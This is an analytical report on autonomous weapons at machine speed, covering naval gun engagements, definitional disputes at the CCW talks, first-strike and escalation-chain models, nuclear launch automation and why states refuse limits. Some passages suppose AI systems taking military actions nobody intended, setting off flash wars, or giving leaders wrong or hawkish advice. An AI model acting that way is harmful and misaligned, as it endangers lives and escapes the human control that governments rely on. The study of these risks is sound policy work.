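# Military autonomy at machine speed and international stability: escalation, arms racing and why states resist shared control

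## What machine speed means and why it bears on war between states

Military autonomy is the use of machines to do work in war that people used to do, above all finding and attacking targets. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces want such systems for reasons that include lower costs, safer soldiers and speed, and speed matters most for relations between states. A machine can sense, decide and act within seconds, sometimes milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review each step. Military writers call this machine speed. Analysts disagree about whether machine speed could start or widen a war that no government wants, and about why governments that see the danger have accepted so few limits.

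### Why navies let guns fire by themselves

On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran backs, fired a cruise missile that came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. The ship destroyed it with its Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, cites an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former navy captain, that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds brought it down. American warships normally engage such missiles at eight miles or more, which at that speed leaves about 48 seconds. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official declined to say why the ship had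 resorted to the Phalanx, its last line of defence. Lendon does not report whether the gun was in automatic mode, so a sailor may have ordered it to fire.

In May 1987 an Iraqi F-1 fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The attack makes a clearer case for automatic fire because the ship's Phalanx gun never fired. According to the chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an officer noticed the jet change course at 21:07, and nobody could find the captain. At 21:08, as the pilot fired the second missile, the crew put the Phalanx in standby. At 21:09 a lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer directing the ship's defence. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that only a few seconds remained after the lookout's sighting,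 and that the crew was still switching the gun from manual to automatic. In manual mode the radar tracks a missile but the gun will not fire. "If they had flipped the switch to automatic, it would have worked," one source said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, though investigators were also looking into a fault in the gun.

The Stark is an imperfect test of people against machines, because the crew lost time at several points, some well before the last seconds, and the gun may have been faulty. But each delay came from a person having to notice something, tell someone or throw a switch, and automatic mode removes most of those steps. An officer still makes a decision, but makes it before the attack, by setting the gun to fire at whatever meets certain criteria without knowing what will come.

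### Automatic, autonomous and the person in the loop

Few people object to a gun that shoots at missiles. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, class such defences as "automatic". These systems are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at inanimate targets, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits and in fairly orderly surroundings. Altmann and Sauer call a system "autonomous" if it operates without supervision for an extended period, in open and changing surroundings, against many kinds of target, including people. Such a system may also adapt its behaviour.

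Altmann and Sauer call the contrast a "helpful mental exercise" and do not claim that it sorts real weapons neatly. Some automatic defences already fire back at the source of incoming shells, so they attack a place where people are and blur the line between defence and offence. Israel's Harpy is also hard to classify. Crews usually launch it with specific objectives already programmed, but it can then circle for up to two and a half hours, so *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) places it between categories. The longer a weapon searches, the less its operator knows about what it will hit, when and where.

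Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence and from drones. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, a remotely operated drone can leave every decision about force to its human operator, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. One example, the Phalanx, entered service in 1980.

Weapons can also be sorted by how much control a person has over their attacks. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A human out of the loop cannot approve or stop an attack in time. These categories describe how a weapon is used more than how it was built. A Phalanx has a person in the loop in manual mode, for example, but its crew can change that by turning a switch. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same criticism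 of the official American categories, because many existing weapons meet more than one definition depending on their mode, including C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

Speed can leave a supervisor too little time to intervene, which for practical purposes puts them out of the loop even if nobody has switched the weapon's mode. According to the manual, a sailor with a hand on the cut-off during the last four seconds of the Gravely engagement would have been on the loop. But to intervene, the sailor would have had to notice a mistake, judge it and act while the gun was already firing.

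### Why "autonomous weapon" has no agreed definition

The 2012 US directive covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", including those that a person supervises and can override. The meaning of "select" is unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of these weapons, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* whether the test is to "detect" a target or to "select" one. Any homing missile detects a target, but far fewer weapons choose one among several.

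Britain adopted a much stricter definition in 2011, when its defence ministry described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this comes close to requiring a machine with general intelligence. A rule based on the British definition would have covered no weapon that armies owned. Under the American definition, autonomous weapons are old, and the think tank CNAS (2021) counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions. One design was an army missile that would carry six submunitions up to 190 miles. Each submunition would search for its own armoured vehicle within a group that a person had chosen. The army never fielded that version, but American forces did use an air-dropped weapon that worked on the same principle.

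Definitions matter because they determine which weapons a future rule would cover. This explains much of the haggling among members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. During a week of talks in September 2025, their draft referred to systems that can "select and engage" a target, and whether to add "identify" was among the most disputed points, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding the word would narrow the definition, since a weapon would have to perform all three functions to be covered. By December, the draft in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage".

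The members' expert group kept all three verbs in the text it adopted in September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result a "working characterization" and explained how to read it, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing day. He said the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have chosen and a category of targets within which the system chooses. On that reading, a submunition that attacks one tank in a column chosen by a person would seem to fall outside the definition, while the same submunition sent to look for any tank would fall inside. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the document in the last hours. The wording is not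 binding and leaves the American and other national definitions in place.

### Stability, and two ways to lose it

A gun that stops a missile a few hundred yards away does not endanger peace, but fast systems become a worry when rivals depend on them against each other. Strategic stability is a Cold War term for a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first or to build up rapidly against each other. War is still possible in a stable situation, but according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, it should start only because someone deliberately chose it.

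Altmann and Sauer divide stability into two kinds, using 1985 definitions from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. Crisis stability concerns the incentive to attack first during a confrontation, and especially to attack before there is time to gather reliable information. Missiles with several warheads weakened it by making each superpower more afraid of a first strike, which increased the pressure to launch before enemy warheads landed. Arms-race stability concerns whether one side's deployment provokes a larger one by the other. A state that builds missile defences, for example, may prompt its rival to add enough warheads to get through them, which prompts more defences. Instability of one kind can lead to the other. Altmann and Sauer cite nuclear submarines, which states developed partly because they feared their other weapons would not survive an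 attack.

Those submarines provide second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Hidden at sea, they can still fire after the bases on land are gone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this capability as the central issue. A government has little reason to take risks with software to gain a few minutes unless it doubts that its forces would survive an attack.

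Wars can also grow without anyone choosing to escalate them. Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act affects the other side in a way that was not intended. For example, a navy lays sensors in a strait to track enemy submarines for ordinary tactical reasons, and the enemy concludes that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Accidental escalation starts from an act nobody ordered, as when control software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and opens fire. Better testing should reduce accidents, but it does little about inadvertent escalation, in which every sensor and weapon may work as designed. A flash war, a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene, could begin in either way.

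### Two questions that people often run together

Delegation means that a state gives a machine authority to act. Shared control means that a state gives another state or an international body a say over, or a view into, its weapons, warning systems or technology. A state can allow a lot of one and little of the other. For example, it could require a person to approve every shot but refuse foreign inspectors, or it could let software fire its interceptors while a rival's officials count its launchers.

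In Geneva, Turkey and Russia both accepted some restraint on machines but refused to let others inspect them or set the terms. Turkey said it was ready to accept the September 2026 text, which refers to human control, on the understanding that nothing in it required anyone to share source code or training data. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the laws of war and added that each state should decide on its forms and methods.

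The questions do overlap, though, on verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Altmann and Sauer observe that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, since the only difference can be a checkbox on a screen. They think no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and that a state that wanted to cheat could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. If they are right, a treaty on delegation needs more shared control than states have so far been willing to grant.

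### The claim in three steps

The argument that machine speed threatens peace comes in three steps, and they can fail separately.

Machine speed removes the time for human checks. Ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and during the Cold War people used that time to identify false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction when his warning system showed an American attack, and he was right. Four seconds would not be long enough for that kind of judgment. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders dislike limiting their own choices, so they may keep slow human judgment where a mistake would do the most harm.

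Competition then pushes all states toward machine speed. In 2016, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but conceded in the same remarks that a rival more willing to do so might force it to reconsider. Altmann and Sauer argue that software is easy to copy and steal, so a lead would not last.

The last step in the argument is that states will not accept binding limits. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without committing to make it binding. Yet in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, so rivals can at least declare a limit together.

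Nobody can test the whole argument directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that the adoption of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to measure its effect. The available evidence is indirect, and no one kind covers all three steps of the argument. Theory can explain how fast systems might turn a crisis into a war and why rivals race. Wargames with human players, and simulations in which AI models make the decisions, test parts of that theory in invented crises. Accident records show how automated defences and warning systems have failed, and the wars since 2019 show how much autonomy armies use in combat. Evidence on whether states will bind themselves comes from official directives and votes, the history of weapons limits since 1899, and attempts at shared control since 1946.

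## Theory: how speed could turn a crisis into a war

Theorists describe three ways speed could turn a crisis into a war that neither side wants. A government may attack because it fears an attack. Automated weapons may trigger each other. A fast conventional war may also rush the leaders of nuclear states into decisions they would otherwise take slowly. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so an objection that weakens one may not weaken the others.

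### Striking first out of fear

The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the argument about fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The text in Schelling (1980), a reprint of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may fire in what he regards as self-defence, because he thinks that the other is about to shoot or that the other expects him to shoot.

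Three numbers can describe the same predicament between two states. The table gives the losses to one of them, counting peace as zero.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | b |
| State strikes | a | c |

Even a successful first strike costs something, so a is above zero. Waiting while the rival strikes costs b, the worst result. If both strike at once, each pays c, which is less than b. Call p the government's own estimate of the probability that the rival will strike. Waiting then costs p × b on average, and striking costs p × c + (1 − p) × a. Striking becomes the cheaper choice when

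p > a / (a + b − c).

This threshold depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. A state that strikes a rival who would have waited suffers an avoidable loss of a. If it waits and the rival strikes, it loses b instead of c, so the avoidable loss is b − c. Schelling's own formula is equivalent, comparing the odds of an attack with the ratio of these two avoidable losses.

Suppose a = 60, b = 100 and c = 80. (All the worked figures in this section are illustrative.) The threshold is 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75, so the government should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack at 75% or more. Now suppose both sides have weapons that can destroy much of an enemy's force before it leaves the ground. A first strike meets less retaliation, so a falls to 20. A government that strikes at the same moment as its enemy can use forces it would have lost by waiting, so c falls to 60. The threshold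 drops to 20 / (20 + 40), or 0.33. If intelligence officers put the chance of an attack at one half, the government would wait in the first case and go to war in the second, although it still prefers peace and has not become more aggressive.

Machine speed could move the threshold either way. If swarms of drones can wreck an air force's runways before anyone reacts, the threshold falls, because a side loses less by striking first and more by waiting. Fast defences raise the threshold. If both sides can stop most of a first salvo, for example, the figures might be a = 60, b = 90 and c = 85, which gives a threshold of 0.92. Altmann and Sauer expect attackers to gain more than defenders, because autonomous swarms would keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, cost little, and be hard to stop when they come from many directions at once. The two concede that states do not necessarily use a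 weapon more because it is cheap, and they base their argument on the combination of these features.

A weapon can also make its owner less safe by being easy to destroy. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked with the same threshold, which he called the "critical risk", in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His example was a plan to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise attack could destroy most of them, so although they might seem to strengthen deterrence, they would add little to American retaliation and a lot to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then need to be less certain of an American attack before striking looked better than waiting. The American threshold would fall too, because the United States would gain more by going first. Missiles on submarines, which survive an attack, raise the Soviet threshold.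 Drones parked in the open near a border would be more like Ellsberg's missiles in Europe than like missiles on submarines, even if their software were very advanced.

Schelling found, surprisingly, that fear does not build up by itself between calm, well-informed opponents. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. Worry about the other side's worry either added nothing to the risk of war or made war certain. In his example, a side had reason to strike first if it put the chance of being attacked above 0.5. When each side had a 0.2 chance of attacking wrongly, both held back, because each knew that neither had reason to strike. When one side's chance was 0.8, the other had reason to strike first, the reckless side could see this, and both attacked.

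A gradual spiral needs something else, such as nervousness or an imperfect warning system. Schelling imagined a system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, its owner can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A frightened government will choose to react on weaker evidence, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices and does the same. Depending on how strongly each responds, their alarm either settles at a higher level or keeps growing. This model fits automated weapons well, because software that has only seconds to respond cannot wait for more evidence, so someone must decide before the crisis how much is enough.

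Schelling saw an exception, because a rival with an alert warning system is also harder to surprise, which weakens the motive to attack it. He therefore thought a state might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, much as a businessman might buy a padlock for a partner who could not afford one, so that neither could empty their shared vault alone.

Better machines could ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, warns that fighting at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation, but adds that autonomous systems could give leaders more time in a crisis. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to detect and confirm the launch. If software does that work in two minutes, leaders have 18 minutes to think instead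 of 12.

New weapons may take that time away again. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, estimates that boost-glide missiles cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to under ten. These missiles travel about as fast as older long-range missiles but manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders see them later. If the estimate is right, six minutes saved by software would not make up the loss. Any minutes gained would also help only if leaders used them to think, and they could instead use them to launch sooner.

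### Machines that react to machines

Automated weapons could also start fighting even if no government has decided to strike. Suppose that each engagement, meaning one weapon firing on one target, provokes R more engagements on average. The first engagement leads to R others, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the chain averages 1 / (1 − R) engagements before the shooting stops, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, though a real chain would stop when the weapons ran out.

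This formula does not include speed, so a chain with R at 0.9 dies out and a chain with R at 1.2 grows whether a cycle takes two seconds or a day. Speed determines how much time people have to intervene. If a cycle takes two seconds, and an officer needs a minute to grasp what is happening and order a halt, 30 rounds will have passed. At R = 1.2, the thirtieth round alone contains about 237 engagements, and the total is about 1,400. If a cycle takes ten minutes, the same 30 rounds last five hours, and officers on both sides have time to telephone someone.

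Neither side can work out R alone, because it depends on both sides' rules. Suppose side A's software responds to each engagement with an average of 0.8 engagements of its own, and side B's with 1.5. Every two rounds multiply the fighting by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so the chain grows. If both sides used A's software, the fighting would die out. A's engineers could therefore test it in exercises for years, find it restrained, and still not know how it would behave against B's.

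Altmann and Sauer describe how such a chain might begin. In a severe political crisis, two states expect war and have swarms deployed close to each other. The control software on each side must react to signs of attack within a split second, either by evading or by shooting back before it loses its own weapons. One side's software then mistakes a glint of sunlight, an abrupt manoeuvre by the other swarm or a fault in its own sensors for an attack. Its swarm fires and the other fires back, turning the crisis into a war or a small war into a larger one. The scenario also shows Schelling's problem on a small scale, since a swarm that will lose its weapons by waiting has a low threshold for striking.

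Altmann and Sauer argue that states could neither rehearse such encounters nor foresee every outcome, citing cases from commerce. In April 2011, the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million, before one of the sellers intervened. The price took weeks to climb that high, so the cause was less speed than lack of supervision. The American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 was much faster, and automatic trading halts cut it short. Altmann and Sauer argue that a stock exchange has an authority that can stop everyone at once, but there is no such authority above states.

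They note that their claim applies only when both sides have such weapons. A swarm may do terrible damage to an army without one, but that army has no algorithm to respond to the attack.

Distance also limits the speed of combat, because a weapon has to travel to its target even if software decides to launch it in a millisecond. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 50 miles away, so deciding to launch it a minute sooner changes little. In two seconds that drone covers about 100 yards, and a missile at 600 miles an hour covers a third of a mile. Two-second cycles are therefore possible only between forces that are already very close, or with weapons that act almost instantly at any distance, such as lasers, jamming and attacks on computer networks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, similarly argues that AI as a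 whole is unlikely to change the strategic balance in isolation and that the danger comes from AI reinforcing other advanced weapons, including hypersonic ones.

This objection narrows the flash war scenario but does not rule it out. Rival ships and aircraft do shadow each other at short range in a crisis, and the swarm scenario assumes no more than that. But a one-minute clash that wrecked a few hundred drones would not yet be the war that theorists fear, and leaders would then have hours to decide what to do. They might accept that the clash was a malfunction, although a state whose software has misfired may find that hard to prove. A brief exchange could be more dangerous if one side's automated attack on computer networks spread into the systems that control the other's nuclear forces, because the other side might take it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

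The chain reaction needs both speed and a lack of human control, because if officers had to approve each shot, even fast weapons would exchange fire only as quickly as the officers did. The talk summary in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* separates these two features of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control over choices in battle, and raises the question of how each affects arms races and the stability of deterrence. A weapon can have one feature without the other. For example, a naval mine is slow but needs no human decision once it is laid, while a ballistic missile is very fast but a person can decide when to launch it.

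It may be difficult to keep officers supervising autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) reports an argument that supervisors who cannot react in time become liabilities. A commander who believes this will want to remove them even from weapons that do not need to act quickly.

### Pressure on nuclear decisions

An army that uses AI to find targets, coordinate units and advise commanders hopes to act before its opponent can respond. If the opponent has nuclear weapons, its leaders may fear that they will lose the war, or their lives, before they can make a reasoned decision about using them. They could respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. They could also authorise field commanders in advance to launch or, at the extreme, delegate the launch to a machine. These measures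 protect the ability to retaliate but leave people less chance to catch a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reviews this reasoning and adds that people under time pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, so leaders in a hurry may also think less well.

The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that came close to automating nuclear retaliation. By most accounts, when it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats Perimeter as a precedent and suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to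 weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter also let leaders put off the decision, because those who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

Better tracking could also add to the pressure. Truck-mounted missiles, like submarines, are second-strike forces that survive by hiding. Drones could watch an area for the trucks for long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence almost as it arrives. Sensors laid in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. RAND (2018), a paper based on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security, warns that AI might make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, on purpose or by accident. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), one concern was that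 new tools could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. In Schelling's terms, a government that expects to lose its missiles by waiting has a high b, even if the enemy couldn't actually destroy them.

Horowitz doubts the technical claim. To disarm a country with mobile missiles, an attacker would have to know where every truck was at once, pass that information to its weapons and hit all the trucks before they moved. If a weapon takes 15 minutes to arrive and a truck drives at 25 miles an hour, the truck may be six miles away by then. At sea, small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long, and watching even the known narrow passages would take a huge number of sensors.

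The argument about trucks is weaker where armed drones already circle overhead, because the weapon is minutes or seconds from its target. AI Frontiers reports that in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American drones hunted hidden launchers in this way while Iranian crews tried to fire first. But those launchers carried conventional weapons, so missing a few was tolerable in a way that missing a few nuclear missiles would not be. Drones circling over Russia or China would also have to survive air defences. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking even if a machine far more intelligent than people directed it. They reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

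Horowitz also responds to the fear of rapid conventional defeat. He argues that nuclear states already plan for wars that go badly and quickly, since that is when they would consider using nuclear weapons, so losing faster does not by itself make deterrence fail. But he admits that some states run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems. An attack meant to blind an army could then also blind the nuclear forces, which would be inadvertent escalation.

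### Whether commanders would give up control

The most common reply to these arguments is that armed forces and their leaders want to keep control. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The commentary in AI Frontiers predicts that no government will delegate a nuclear launch. It argues that politicians think too highly of their own judgement to do so, and that dictators are even less willing to share authority. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

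Horowitz, by contrast, sees reasons for dictators to automate. They distrust their own soldiers, who may refuse an order to use nuclear weapons or turn on the government, and software lets a small group of loyalists do work that once needed many officers. Both accounts can be right, because a dictator might keep the decision to launch but use machines to replace the people between that decision and the weapon. The dictator would not have delegated the launch, but fewer officers would be in a position to report a malfunction, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

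A promise to keep humans in control of a launch also does little to guarantee the quality of the information on which the decision depends. Software can sort the radar signals, rank the threats and estimate how much time is left, while the president still decides whether to launch. If the software gets these wrong and people trust it anyway, the human in the loop approves a decision based on its errors. In a commentary in AI Frontiers that makes a similar argument, the writer expects that people, not AI, would start any nuclear war, but thinks AI makes one more likely through arms racing, misjudgement and shorter decision times.

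The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak reach a calmer conclusion in a study that RAND summarised in November 2025. They examine six ways in which AI might cause a war:

- one state gains an advantage and sees an opportunity for aggression;
- a state attacks to stop a rival from gaining one;
- AI makes aggression cheaper in lives and money;
- economic and social upheaval at home tempts leaders to pick a fight abroad;
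- AI systems take military actions that nobody intended;
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

They judge all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the risk further.

Machine speed mainly affects the risks of unintended actions and bad advice, and some safeguards against these withstand it better than others. Nuclear deterrence works at any speed as long as both sides can retaliate, so it does restrain leaders after a clash between drones. But human oversight and crisis management take time, and the argument about machine speed is that this time will disappear. RAND's conclusion depends on governments preserving it. The conclusion's wording also does not rule out a smaller war, or a war in which AI is one cause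 among several.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to settle the dispute by asking when each side would be right. He argues that the danger depends on the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works, and that the gap changes over time.

In the early period, users expect too much of the technology and stop checking it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, is then at its strongest. A government might let an algorithm take over early warning, or believe that AI surveillance gives it an advantage worth gambling on in a crisis. Horowitz thinks stability is most at risk in this period.

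Accidents and disappointments then push trust too low, even as the technology improves. His historical example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already good enough to use. Undertrust is also dangerous, because if software could spot a false alarm sooner than officers can, a force that refuses to use it makes more errors than it needs to. With experience, users reach what he calls calibration, where their trust matches what the system can do and both kinds of mistake become less common.

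He does not claim that every technology follows this path. Some improve steadily with no burst of enthusiasm, and early accidents can make an armed force abandon a system. He also thinks that a little undertrust might be healthy in a missile-warning system, because it would guard against automation bias. He sees the most danger when AI improves at a moderate pace, because enthusiasm can then be high enough for governments to deploy a system that still has serious faults. If AI improves very slowly, armed forces will judge it unready and not use it, and if it improves very quickly, it may become reliable before they depend on it.

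In this account, a state's willingness to take the risks depends on its confidence in its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from risky software, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept an unreliable system because the alternative looks worse. Horowitz contrasts American caution with Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21, and in 2018 President Putin described an underwater drone that would carry a large nuclear weapon. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with secure forces.

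On this account, two groups of careful people can disagree because one may be describing the period of overtrust and the other the period after it. A testable prediction is that the states most confident of retaliating will automate least. Comparing the United States with Russia is a weak test because Russia is autocratic as well as less sure of its conventional strength, and Horowitz expects autocracies to take more risks for separate reasons. A better test would be a democracy that doubts its deterrent or an autocracy that trusts its own.

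Advances in AI may also weaken a government's confidence that it can retaliate. If better tracking makes the government doubt that its submarines can hide, it loses some of the confidence that was supposed to keep it cautious. It may then automate, which could alarm its rival and lead to something like Schelling's runaway warning systems. Horowitz recognises the threat from tracking but thinks it is distant, so his reassurance depends on that technical judgement.

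Calibration also needs experience, and this is where the account is weakest. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation app because they see it get things right or wrong several times a week. There is no record of real nuclear attacks against which to check a warning algorithm, and Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train one on simulated data. Two hostile swarms pose a similar problem, because each side can practise only against its own guess at the other's software. Armed forces may well learn how far to trust target recognition, which they can check every day in a war, but never learn this for the systems whose failure would matter most. A clash between swarms could also start without any doubt about nuclear retaliation, so confidence in second-strike forces would do little to prevent the first shots, although it might help to keep the fighting small afterwards.

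### Quantities that nobody has measured

Horowitz finds the evidence thin, and *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same complaint about the idea that AI destabilises relations between states. It says researchers have explored this idea only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. Ellsberg gave a similar warning about his own framework in 1960, calling it "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions", though he thought it better than the cruder models that policymakers carried in their heads.

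Theory shows that a lower a or a larger gap between b and c makes war easier to start. It cannot establish what values a frightened president would assign to a, b and c, whether presidents weigh costs in this way at all, or whether an officer with 18 minutes would use the extra six to doubt the warning. Researchers can get at least rough answers to these questions by putting people in invented crises and watching what they do. They cannot find R this way, because its value between two real forces depends on rules that both sides keep secret, and each government knows only its own.

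## Theory: why states race, and why they refuse limits or shared control

In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar already face each other with guns. States get into that position through choices they make years earlier about which systems to build and how much authority to give them. A government may believe that machine speed makes crises more dangerous and automate anyway, because the value of its own restraint depends on what its rival does.

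### Two states that both prefer restraint

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Autonomous defences raise the same problem, because a swarm that can stop an air raid on its owner's bases also makes it safer for the owner to raid another state's bases.

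Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet each may go after a rabbit if he doubts the others. The table replaces the hunters with two states deciding whether to let their weapons attack at machine speed. It gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the rival's values mirror them. (The payoffs here, like all the worked figures in this section, are illustrative.)

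| | Rival restrains itself | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State automates | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average and automation is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above 2/3. A government that puts q at 60% will therefore automate, and if its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back.

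The answer changes if each state can see whether the other has automated and still has time to respond. A state that sees its rival holding back does best to hold back too, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3. The rival knows this, so it can safely hold back first, and neither state has to trust the other.

Jervis thinks the fear of being the only one to hold back is the main driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. If being the only one to hold back is worth 1 to a state instead of 0, the threshold for q falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This supports Horowitz's view that states with secure second-strike forces have less reason to gamble on software.

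Restraint is harder if a government would rather automate alone than see both sides hold back. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the table produces this case, the prisoner's dilemma. Automating is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so seeing the rival hold back no longer gives the government a reason to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same payoffs to set out the argument for racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most able people at every mental task. They reject that argument, partly because they think racing would endanger the racer too.

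Even here, restraint can last if the two states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose a state that cheats gets 4 in each round until its rival notices, after which both automate permanently and get 2 each. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. If the rival notices after one round, restraint is the better choice when d is at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.87 if it takes five. Restraint therefore depends on detecting cheating quickly, and a rival that could win a war before anyone noticed would face no retaliation in later rounds.

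Governments may also misjudge which game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider that neither country might build.

### Why governments turn limits down

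Theorists give five main reasons why states refuse limits or shared control, and each has a weak point. States fear losing ground to rivals, they are unsure how future governments will act, the technology has both civilian and military uses, states believe they can hold a lasting lead, and inspectors would see their secrets.

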